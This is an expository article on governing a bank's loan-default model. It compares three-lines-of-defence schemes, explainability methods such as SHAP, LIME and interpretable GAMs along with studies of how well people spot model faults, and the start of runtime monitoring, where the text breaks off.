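# Three Lines of Defence for AI Models in Production: Explainability, Monitoring and Audit

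## The three lines and the three checks

The three lines of defence divide responsibility for risk inside an organisation. Some people own a risk, others oversee how the owners handle it, and internal auditors assess the work of both. Financial firms have used the arrangement since at least 2003. Companies that run machine-learning models have since borrowed the phrase, often for a different arrangement in which data scientists explain a model while they build it, a production team monitors it in use, and independent auditors test its outputs.

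The three lines and the three checks are alike mostly in number. The lines are roles that people hold as owner, overseer or auditor, and someone in any of these roles may need any of the evidence that the checks provide about a model, which consists of explanations, monitoring results and audit findings. A bank can fill every role without knowing whether its model predicts as well this year as last, or collect all the evidence without giving anyone the authority to act on it.

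### How a tested model can still do harm

In bank supervision, a model is a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. This definition comes from the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the US Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued in April 2026. The definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules.

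Suppose a bank has built such a model to predict default (failure to repay as agreed) on consumer loans. The bank receives 100,000 applications a year. For each one, the model uses facts such as income, existing debt and missed payments to estimate the probability that the borrower will default within twelve months. The bank declines anyone whose probability is above a cut-off.

The model consists of gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether the applicant missed a payment last year, and each path through the questions ends in a number. One small tree predicts poorly, so gradient boosting adds up hundreds of them. The training program starts from a constant guess, works out how wrong it is on each past loan, fits a small tree to those errors, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the running score, and repeats. After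 $M$ rounds, an applicant with inputs $x$ has the score $F(x)$ and the predicted probability of default $p(x)$:

$$F(x) = F_0 + \eta \sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x), \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-F(x)}}$$

Here $F_0$ is the constant guess, $f_m(x)$ is the number from tree $m$, and $\eta$ is the fraction, often 0.1 or less. With the usual measure of error for yes-or-no outcomes, the next tree fits the error $y - p$, where $y$ is 1 for a loan that defaulted and 0 for one that did not. If the trees so far give a past borrower a probability of 0.1, the error is 0.9 if that borrower defaulted and −0.1 if they repaid. The loans that earlier trees got most wrong therefore have the most influence on later trees. Anyone can read one of these trees, but nobody can read several hundred at once and say why a particular applicant came out at 0.23.

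In this example, the bank learns whether a loan defaulted only after twelve months. By the time the bank knows how the first day's loans turned out, the model has scored about 100,000 more applications. The bank never learns whether the applicants it declined would have defaulted.

Before launch, the data scientists test the model on past loans kept out of the training data, and it predicts their outcomes well. This is real evidence, but only about past applicants, one version of the model and one use of it.

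If the bank starts to advertise on a price-comparison site, it will attract applicants unlike its old branch customers. *Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems* (2020) traces unexpected behaviour in operation both to new patterns in the data and to changes in the computing environment. For example, a software update that supplies monthly income where the model expects annual income would ruin the predictions even if the model itself had not changed.

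The model changes too. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, a University of Tokyo policy paper by Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), notes that AI systems are regularly retrained after release, which means that the version in use may be one that nobody tested. For a lender, retraining can also leave errors in place. If the model wrongly rates some group of applicants as risky, the bank declines them and collects no repayment records from them, so next year's training data contains nothing to correct the mistake.

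The Federal Reserve warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misapply it. A manager who uses the loan model's probabilities to set small-business credit limits is using them for a purpose nobody checked. A model with good average accuracy can also treat some applicants badly, for instance where postcode acts as a stand-in for ethnicity.

Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. The US regulators, as bank supervisors, count only adverse financial consequences, which leaves out harm to an applicant wrongly refused a loan. Validation assesses whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. It normally comes before first use, but the regulators accept that a model may be used sooner if there is an urgent business need, with limits on its use or closer monitoring in the meantime.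 They also accept that material risk can remain after rigorous validation, so somebody has to stay responsible for the model once it is running.

### Who reports to whom

The dominant account of that responsibility comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body with more than 200,000 members. Britain's Financial Services Authority noted in 2003 that many firms had already adopted the three lines, according to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), and the IIA published its own first paper on them ten years later. When it revised the scheme in July 2020, the IIA (2020) dropped "defense" from the name, reasoning that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves. Writers on machine learning have tended to keep the old name.

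In the 2020 version, a governing body, usually a board of directors, answers to the organisation's stakeholders and delegates running the organisation to management. Management includes both the first and second lines. People in first-line roles provide the products and services and manage the risks that come with them. For the loan model, these are the lending department and the data scientists. People in second-line roles use specialist knowledge of risk to support, monitor and challenge the first line. At the bank, they would include the risk staff who validate models and the compliance officers who know lending law. The IIA still leaves responsibility for managing the risk with the first line.

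Internal audit, the third line, gives management and the board independent assurance and advice on whether governance and risk management are adequate and effective. At the bank, internal auditors would ask whether the validators had the skill to challenge the data scientists, whether they did so, and what happened to their objections.

The reporting lines follow from that job. Management reports to the board on results and risks. The head of internal audit also reports primarily to the board, which hires and fires that person, approves the audit plan and its budget, and holds private sessions without managers present. If the bank's chief risk officer set the auditors' budget instead, a finding that the risk department had approved the loan model without properly checking it would go to the person it embarrassed, who could also shrink the next year's audit.

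The risk department may also report to the board, and the law requires something similar at some financial firms. But in the IIA's view, second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their support and challenge form part of management's decisions. Internal auditors protect their independence by staying out of such decisions. They also decline to give assurance on any activity they run or recently ran, so the board has to bring in a qualified outsider for those activities.

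The IIA gives two cautions that matter a good deal for machine learning. First, the lines are roles, not departments, so one team or even one person may hold both first-line and second-line duties. Second, all the roles operate at the same time, despite the numbering.

The IIA replaced the 2020 paper with a new statement on July 8, 2026. The statement keeps the core structure, as Mims notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026), and internal audit still reports to the board. People still disagree about whether the arrangement reduces risk.

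### Three questions about one model

None of this settles what anyone should look at. Three checks supply the evidence, and they answer different questions.

Explainability is the degree to which people can be given a correct account of why a model produces its outputs. For the loan model, this account is often a feature attribution, which divides the output among the inputs to show, for example, how much of an applicant's score comes from missed payments and how much from existing debt. Runtime monitoring uses automated checks on the model's inputs, outputs and results while it is in use to determine whether it still works. An output-based audit is an independent test that relies on the model's outputs and not on its internal workings. An auditor might submit pairs of applications that differ in one respect and compare the decisions to judge whether they are acceptable to someone who did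 not build the model.

The answer to one of these questions can be good while the answer to another is bad. If a large local employer closes, for example, long service in one job might stop being a sign of a safe borrower. The explanation that long service lowered an applicant's predicted risk would still be correct, because the model has not changed, and only a comparison with new data would reveal the problem. Similarly, the monitoring team could have nothing to report, because applicants look the same as last year and defaults arrive at the predicted rate, while the bank declines members of one ethnic group twice as often as others with similar finances. An auditor could find that disparity from the decisions alone but could not tell which of the model's inputs was responsible. The data scientists would need an explanation to correct it.

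*The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) uses only two questions, "How does the AI model behave?" and "Does the AI model behave as expected?", and places both performance over time and audit under the second. But "expected" can mean different things in monitoring and audit. A monitoring team usually compares a model with its builders' expectations, such as the accuracy they measured before launch. An auditor can apply an outside standard, which has to be settled first. For fairness audits, Ema and colleagues ask the parties to agree beforehand on what fairness means. A model can fail the auditor's standard even if it meets all its builders' expectations.

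One check can supply evidence for another. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) reports why data scientists at organisations that did not yet use explanation techniques wanted them. They wanted help with debugging, with drift in a model's inputs and predictions after release, and, at financial firms, with the internal audit required for every deployed model. Some wanted to change an input slightly and see whether the output jumped, since a large jump can indicate an unstable model. An auditor can therefore use a technique from the development stage, which is one more reason to distinguish the kind of evidence from the person who uses it.

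### Two ways of joining the schemes

In *Beyond Explainability* (2018), Burt, Shirrell and colleagues applied the three lines to machine learning. The team came from Immuta, a data-management company, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit. They concluded that because the makers of many powerful models cannot fully explain them, organisations should also manage the risk through people and procedures. They based their approach on the US bank guidance of the time, which regulators replaced in 2026, and especially on its demand for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

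Their first line develops and tests the model. It consists of data owners, who look after the data, and data scientists, who write down the model's objectives and assumptions. The second line validates the model. Data scientists from outside the project check the technical work, and legal staff check the legal risk. The third line reviews the model and its assumptions periodically, at least every six months. The level of scrutiny in each line should depend on what is at stake, so a model that recommends films needs less than one that guides medical care.

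The loan model's first six-monthly review will come too early to compare its live predictions with outcomes. By then the model will have scored about 50,000 applications, but none of the resulting loans will have reached twelve months. The reviewers can still examine inputs, decisions and paperwork.

Burt and colleagues want validators to build models on other projects so that expertise spreads. The IIA's version allows this, since one person may hold both kinds of role. But in their checklist for the third line, Burt and colleagues also ask whether its members have enough authority to pull a risky model from production. This departs from the IIA's version, because withdrawing a model is a management decision, which the IIA's internal auditors must not make. Anyone who sets up a third line on the 2018 pattern therefore has to choose between a reviewer who can stop the model and an auditor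 who has no part in running it.

In this scheme, automated alerts from production monitoring go to the data owners and data scientists of the first line, and monitoring is not a line in itself. The organisation records what set off each alert and how people responded, so that second-line and third-line reviewers can check this later. The consultancy Deloitte likewise expects model owners to keep monitoring a model's performance after development.

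Other schemes make monitoring the second line. Datatron, which sells monitoring software, describes one in an undated post, *The Three “Lines of Defense” Every ML Program Needs*. Data scientists in the lab form the first line, the engineers who deploy the model and watch it in production form the second, and risk and compliance staff, who audit the model, form the third. *I've been building AI for 20 years* (2026), a promotional post by an investor in the software company Deeploy, also has the second line watch the system in production, but fills it with risk and compliance officers.

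| | IIA, 2020 | Burt and colleagues | Datatron |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | Those who provide the service and manage its risks | Data owners and data scientists, who develop and test | Data scientists, who test in the lab |
| Second line | Specialists who support, monitor and challenge | Validators and legal staff, who review | Engineers, who deploy and monitor |
| Third line | Internal audit, which answers to the board | Periodic reviewers | Risk and compliance staff, who audit |

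The Datatron version is understandable, because building, running and auditing happen in that order and the numbers one to three look like a timetable. The IIA's wording also leaves some room for it, since "monitoring" appears among the second-line roles. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, the governance writer Norman Marks complains that the 2026 definition takes in far too much, and gives the example of information security, whose staff both operate controls and advise on them. A monitoring team could claim the same double status. Still, an engineer who deploys the loan model and keeps it running is helping to provide the service, which is first-line work under the IIA's definition.

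Under the 2018 scheme, someone from outside the project examines the loan model before the bank relies on it. Datatron has no such step. Its engineers check that the model behaves in production as it did in the data scientists' lab tests, so they treat the lab's work as the standard. If the model already used postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity in the lab, its behaviour in production would match and the engineers would see no deviation. The risk and compliance staff might find the problem when they came to audit, but by then the bank would have been turning people down for months.

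## Explainability during development

The bank's data scientists can explain the loan model either by building one simple enough for people to read directly, or by building whichever model predicts best and computing an explanation afterwards. People call both approaches "explainable", and much of the argument in this field comes from failing to distinguish them.

A model that is interpretable by design has a restricted form. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that predicts whether someone released from jail will be arrested within two years. Its only rules are to predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and to predict no arrest for everyone else.

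A generalized additive model (GAM) has room for more detail. Its score is a sum of separate terms, one for each input:

$$F(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant and each $f_j$ is a curve of any shape. A bank could print the curves for debt, income and so on, and anyone could work out an applicant's score by reading the height of each curve at the applicant's values and adding the heights to $\beta_0$. Boosted trees can't be separated into one curve per input in this way, because a single tree can split on debt and then on postcode, so that the effect of debt depends on where the applicant lives.

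A post hoc explanation does not change the finished model. A separate program runs the model on many altered inputs, or analyses its structure, and summarises the results. As Rudin points out, the summary describes how the model works, not how the world works.

The right explanation also depends on who wants it. A data scientist looking for faults will want to see thousands of predictions, especially the odd ones, while a refused applicant wants to know about one decision. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles that applicant to specific reasons for the refusal, and *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) lists it, with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, among the rules that have drawn attention to interpretability in lending. "Your postcode raised your predicted risk" could lead a data scientist to suspect discrimination, but the applicant could act on it only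 by moving house. "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" is useful to the applicant but does little to show whether the model is sound.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

The most common post hoc explanation is a feature attribution, and the most common way of computing one comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payment among players who had earned it together. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee applied the idea to predictions under the name SHAP, with the inputs as the players. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), SHAP and another method, LIME, are the methods that credit scoring researchers study most.

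For example, a bank might predict an applicant's risk of default from only two inputs, debt and postcode. If the bank knows neither, the predicted risk is 10%, the average. With debt alone it is 18%, with postcode alone 14%, and with both 20%. Shapley's method splits the 10-percentage-point increase between debt and postcode. What each input adds depends on which one the bank learns first, so the method averages over both orders.

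| Order in which the bank learns the inputs | Debt adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then postcode | 18 − 10 = 8 | 20 − 18 = 2 |
| Postcode, then debt | 20 − 14 = 6 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 7 | 3 |

The method credits debt with 7 points and postcode with 3, which add up to the 10. Measured separately, they would get 8 and 4, or 12 in all. The 2 extra points are an overlap, so the method subtracts 1 from each.

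With more inputs there are more orders, but the principle is the same. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ the prediction when the bank knows only the inputs in the set $S$. The share of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is what $j$ adds once the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before $j$. With two inputs, the fraction is one half for each possible $S$.

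A model usually cannot run without a postcode, so when the postcode is treated as unknown, the program fills the gap with postcodes from other applicants and averages the predictions. Somebody has to choose those other applicants, and the choice affects the result. If the data scientists used only approved borrowers, whose average risk might be 6%, they would have 14 points to divide instead of 10, and the shares would change although the model had not. Filling gaps can also produce impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in one job, and the model's predictions for them mean very little. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, traces many of their failures to undocumented choices. It also warns against reading the numbers causally. Debt's 7 points do not mean that clearing the debt would lower the prediction by 7 points, let alone the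 applicant's real chance of default.

The sum also takes a lot of computation, because twenty inputs have 1,048,576 subsets. KernelSHAP, which works on any model, therefore samples some of them. TreeSHAP uses the structure of tree models to compute the sum quickly, and would be the natural choice for the loan model. For boosted trees, the software usually divides up the raw score $F(x)$ rather than the probability, so the shares are not in percentage points.

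LIME instead makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, often a straight-line one, to the results. The slopes serve as the explanation.

*Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) describes SHAP as reliable partly because the shares always add up to the prediction and an input's share never falls when its contribution to the model rises. Even with these properties, an input that affects the prediction can get a share of zero. Suppose that postcode on its own lowered the prediction from 10% to 8%, but raised it from 18% to 20% once debt was known. Its share would be the average of −2 and +2, which is zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) works through cases where an input that matters to the prediction gets a SHAP score of zero, and finds that there are arbitrarily many models whose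 scores would mislead people in this way.

### Partial dependence and counterfactuals

Shapley values start from one applicant, whereas partial dependence uses all of them. The data scientist sets every applicant's debt to zero, leaves their other details unchanged and averages the model's predictions, then repeats this at $1,000, $2,000 and so on. Plotting the averages gives a curve of predicted risk against debt. *Transforming Credit Risk Analysis* (2025) lists these plots with SHAP and LIME as frequent tools for loan-default models. However, averaging can hide differences between applicants. If more debt raised the prediction for low earners and lowered it for high earners, the curve could be flat.

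A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. The sentence about $1,000 less debt is an example, and Rudin uses a very similar one. This kind of explanation suits refused applicants better than a list of shares because it gives them something to do. Rudin objects that the "smallest" change differs from person to person. One applicant could pay off $1,000 next week, while another would find it easier to add a co-signer, and the bank's database does not record which change is easier for each applicant.

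### What a data scientist can find

Suppose the training data for the loan model includes the number of calls from the bank's collections team. Staff make those calls after a borrower falls behind, so the field predicts default very well in old records but is always zero when someone applies. This is leakage, meaning that the inputs include information from after the event. The usual test on held-back loans would not reveal it, because those records contain the calls too. An attribution would, because collections calls would rank at the top and somebody would ask how an applicant could have any. The problem is common enough that *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) attributes to it differences in accuracy that people might have credited to better models.

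Implausible relations are also visible in the curves. If the curve for missed payments slopes down, so that more missed payments mean less risk, either the data are wrong or something unusual produced the pattern.

The 3 points for postcode show only that the model uses postcode. To find out whether postcode is a stand-in for ethnicity, a protected trait, the data scientists need ethnicity data, or an estimate of it. They can then check whether postcode adds risk mainly for one group.

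They can also make the opposite mistake. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in its own model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin argues that this conclusion did not follow. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. The imitation may predict COMPAS scores well even if COMPAS calculates them differently.

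### The pneumonia model

The standard success story for explainability comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.) But the project also tested a system that learned readable rules, and one of those rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

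The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to discharge would have sent home people in serious danger. Accuracy tests could not have revealed this danger, because the asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care.

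The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, but they dropped the networks because they couldn't tell what other patterns like this the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have looked safe because they got extra care.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to 14,199 of these patients with a GAM that also allowed a few pairs of inputs to interact. It reached an AUC of 0.858, slightly above random forests (0.846) and a boosted model (0.849), and all 56 of its terms could be plotted. The model again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed these two patterns in the 1990s, and the researchers suspected they had the same cause. The strange shape of the heart rate curve led them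 to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, apparently because staff entered zero for anything normal. They could repair the asthma term by deleting it or redrawing it by hand.

A bank could make the same mistake. If its staff phone everyone with past arrears as soon as a payment is late, those borrowers might default less often than average, and a model trained on the results would treat past arrears as a sign of lower risk.

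This case is evidence for models that people can read directly, although people often cite it in favour of explainability in general. Both times, people found the asthma problem by reading such a model, and nobody found it by applying something like SHAP to the neural network. It also helped that everyone knows asthma is dangerous. The same GAM had a jump in risk at age 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not say whether it reflected how doctors treat the very old or was just noise.

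### Whether people notice faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether working data scientists could do this. They took US census data from 1994, trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000, and built in problems like those data scientists had described in interviews. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored the data, six using charts from a GAM and five using charts from SHAP applied to boosted trees. They answered questions that led towards six issues, and any sign of confusion or suspicion about an issue counted as spotting it.

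The eleven participants spotted an average of 2.5 of the six issues. Even this overstates how much the tools helped, because ten of them doubted that a model from 1994 would work on current data, which they could have worked out from the date. Eight saw that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. The other four issues were faults planted in the data, and participants caught these 11 times out of a possible 44. Yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant could see no reason for a spike at age 38 but still decided that it "makes sense".

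In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, at most 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis on a given type of chart meant. Kaur and colleagues gave 97 of them scrambled charts, in which the least important inputs appeared as the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but rated it just as ready for deployment. More experienced respondents were more reluctant to deploy. Respondents spent about 44 minutes on an unfamiliar dataset. A bank's own team would know its data better, so it may well detect such problems more often.

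Kaur and colleagues asked about each problem, whereas Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, looked at what happens when people do not know what to look for. They trained image models to rely on a planted clue unrelated to the task: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as defective if adding the clue to other images made it switch to the associated answer more than 85% of the time. They then tried feature attribution, a method that measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names, and one that ranks the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

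When the researchers knew about a visible clue and tested an image that contained it, attributions highlighted it. They did much worse with the blur. For images without the clue, the only ones that someone unaware of it would think to check, the explanations gave no clear warning. Attributions also produced false alarms, often highlighting the tag in models that did not use it. *Feature salience* (2026) offers a possible reason. In its experiments with watermarks and image brightness, attributions depended on how much a feature stood out, not on how useful it was for predicting the answer.

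Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without an explanation, the median rating for defective models was 4. With an explanation, people who hadn't been told about planted clues gave a median of 3, whichever kind they saw, so they were somewhat warier but still didn't reject the models. The only group to reject them, with a median of 2, had been warned about the clues and had used the concept-based method.

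Adebayo and colleagues tested image models and do not claim that the result carries over to other data. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to their finding by proposing another way of scoring explanations, under which some may be effective at detecting unknown clues. But the method scores only the explanations, and a person still has to notice what they show.

Recent experiments suggest that explanations can make matters worse. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *“Trust Junk” Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the US bar exam and that everyone else will pass. It is 93.7% accurate, but predicting a pass for everyone would be 94.8% accurate. The researchers showed eight of the model's predictions to 83 members of the public. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction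 and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw the model's accuracy figures, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The extra material was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the rest. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the rest. Correll and colleagues chose the material to mislead, so this is a worst case, and their participants were not data scientists. The result is still a reason to be cautious about the polished dashboard a lender might show its managers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a similar effect in experiments with 1,150 people and image classifiers, where participants who saw uninformative explanations became worse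 at predicting what the classifier would do.

People do better when the display is about the fault itself, though in both studies described here someone had already decided to look for bias. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 70 human-resources staff and job seekers a dashboard that compared how a job-matching system treated different groups. Most correctly picked out the group that fared worst, even though their median score on a test of what the dashboard's measures meant was only 43%. The study had no comparison group without the dashboard. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that parole decisions became fairer when people saw a measure of the model's bias beside its advice. The researchers had no access to the real model and used random numbers to make up the explanations, so the experiment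 is evidence about whether people can use a bias warning, but not about whether a bank could produce a correct one.

Together, the experiments suggest that explanations are much better for checking a suspicion than for coming up with one. So before the data scientists working on the loan model look at any charts, they should write down which inputs could contain leaked information, which way each curve should slope and which inputs might stand in for ethnicity. They could also plant a fault in a copy of the model and see whether a colleague finds it.

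### When the explanations disagree

A wrong explanation can mislead even an alert reader, and different explanation methods often give different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy made refusal more likely according to one method and less likely according to another.

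To measure this, Krishna and colleagues compared the lists of most important inputs from pairs of methods. If two top-five lists share three inputs, their agreement is 3/5. Stricter versions also require the shared inputs to have the same rank, the same direction of effect or both. They ran six methods on four datasets, including one with 1,000 German loan applicants and twenty inputs. The methods disagreed more on the loan data than on a criminal-justice dataset with seven inputs, perhaps because there were more ways to differ. Four of the six methods need smooth gradients, which trees lack, so the relevant comparison for the bank's model is between LIME and KernelSHAP.

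The researchers then showed pairs of explanations to about 25 practitioners and asked which they would rely on when the two differed. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. LIME describes how the prediction changes near one applicant, while SHAP compares that applicant with an average, so both can be right. Nearly all the interviewees accepted that the numbers from different methods are not comparable, but they expected the methods to agree on which inputs matter most. A refused applicant would expect the same on learning that the bank's reasons depended on its choice of software. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree, although two methods can agree and both be wrong.

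A better test is to compare a method's output with a known answer. *Target leakage, not model class* does this with an interpretable model whose true ranking of inputs can be calculated. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. KernelSHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500, so it gets more accurate with more samples but takes longer. LIME stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples. Its list of the ten strongest inputs had an overlap score of 0.45 with the true list, or about six inputs in common.

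*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tests how explanations change when an exact age is replaced with an age band, as banks often do. It compares this change with the variation from rerunning the same method, since KernelSHAP and LIME both involve random sampling. Between 0.8% and 5.8% of predictions switched class and overall accuracy hardly moved, yet most individuals got a materially different SHAP attribution. For age, the change exceeded random variation in all six conditions with KernelSHAP but in only two with LIME, because LIME's explanations varied so much between runs. The ranking of inputs barely changed, so giving applicants the top few reasons is more reliable than quoting points for each input.

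*AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports that no explainability method performed best throughout its benchmark. It warns against choosing one by reputation, particularly when people will use the explanation to contest a refusal or meet a disclosure rule.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin draws the more radical conclusion that organisations should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Some of the argument's five premises are stronger than others.

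Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must predict worse, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, which is what a bank has. The three-rule model of rearrest is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, switching algorithms changed performance by 1% at most. Being able to read the results led the team to correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. The studies above mostly support Rudin's view. The pneumonia GAM outperformed the opaque models it was compared with, and the GAM that Kaur and colleagues trained scored 0.907, against 0.904 for their boosted trees. But this does not hold for every simple model. Logistic regression did much worse than neural networks on one of the pneumonia datasets in the 1990s, and modern GAMs owe their accuracy to the same boosting technique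 that the black boxes use.

Rudin argues that an explanation cannot be perfectly faithful to the original model, because if it were, nobody would need the original. And if it is right for 90% of cases, nobody knows which 10% it gets wrong. This is a strong objection to explanations that imitate the whole model, as ProPublica's did. It is weaker against Shapley values, which are not meant to replace the model. The 7 and 3 in the worked example are exactly the quantities the formula defines, but few people who read them have that definition in mind. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions", which seems fair.

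Rudin also criticises explanations for leaving out too much. Her example is an image classifier whose highlighted regions look the same whether they are meant to show evidence for a Siberian husky or for a flute. An attribution for a loan decision is more informative because it names the inputs and gives the direction of each one's effect. It still omits how debt and postcode interact, which a GAM with pairwise terms would show.

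The fourth premise concerns information outside the database. A judge who can't see inside COMPAS may not realise that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and so can't tell how far to adjust the score. A loan officer who knows that an applicant has just inherited a house has the same problem. If the list of inputs were published, the officer would know that the house had not been counted, but only a readable model would help the officer decide how much weight to give it.

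Finally, complicated procedures invite mistakes. If clerks enter 130 factors with a 1% error rate for each, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. This is a reason to use fewer inputs, whether or not the model is interpretable. A boosted model could have only ten inputs, while the second GAM that Caruana and colleagues built, for hospital readmissions, had more than 4,000 terms.

A readable model still needs careful readers, which is another difficulty that Rudin's argument does not address. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people using the GAM read the charts more accurately than people using SHAP and found it easier, but they were just as willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues also cite earlier work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, in which too much transparency overloaded people and made them more likely to follow a model's mistakes.

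Rudin proposes two rules. The strict one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The mild one would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. For the loan model, the mild rule seems hard to object to. The data are a table of named inputs, the kind of data for which Rudin's accuracy claim is best supported, and training a GAM on the same loans would cost the bank little compared with a flawed model. If the GAM did as well, the bank would need a reason other than accuracy to prefer several hundred trees. Rudin admits that interpretable models can take more expertise and computing time to build. Companies that sell predictions also have a motive to keep their models secret, but that motive is weaker for a bank that builds a model for its own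 use.

### What a correct explanation leaves out

Some serious faults would not appear even in a completely accurate account of the bank's model.

A badly chosen target is one flaw that an explanation may not reveal. The loan model predicts default within twelve months, so a borrower who stops paying in month fourteen counts as a success. If the bank sells loans with low payments in the first year, the model may rate them as very safe. The explanation would correctly give the low payments as the reason, which would sound sensible. The pneumonia data had a similar flaw. Hospitals wanted to know which patients would survive at home, but the records showed who had survived with the treatment they got.

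Explanations produced during development also can't detect changes that happen after the model is built. When the large employer in the earlier example closes, the explanation stays correct even though the borrowers' circumstances have changed, because it describes only the model.

Misuse is invisible for much the same reason. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a 2022 talk by Caruana, describes the original pneumonia model, including its asthma term, as correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how likely patients are to die given the care they normally receive, and asthmatics do die less often. A hospital deciding whom to send home would have to repair the model first, even though it would see the same asthma curve as the insurer.

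## Runtime monitoring in production

Someone has to watch the loan model in use to detect changes that happen after the data scientists finish it. This monitoring includes three activities that work at different speeds and detect different faults.

### Three kinds of monitoring

An in-line check examines a single application before the bank acts on it. According to the interview study *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), engineers set fixed limits on values and check that each record has the expected columns and data types. If an application lists an age of 190, the software can withhold the score and send the case to a loan officer. No other kind of monitoring can stop a bad decision before it happens. But because an in-line check looks at one record at a time, it can miss an error that produces a plausible value. In the earlier example, where a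 software update supplies monthly instead of annual income, the model might receive an income of $3,000. That is low for a year but possible, so a limit that accepts real low earners would let it through.

Statistical monitoring would catch this error because it compares a whole batch of applications with a reference batch, usually the training data. A week in which average income falls by more than 90% is obviously wrong, even if each value is possible on its own. Engineers usually run this kind of monitoring too. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) describes on-call shifts of 7 or 14 days, during which one engineer has to respond to any alerts.

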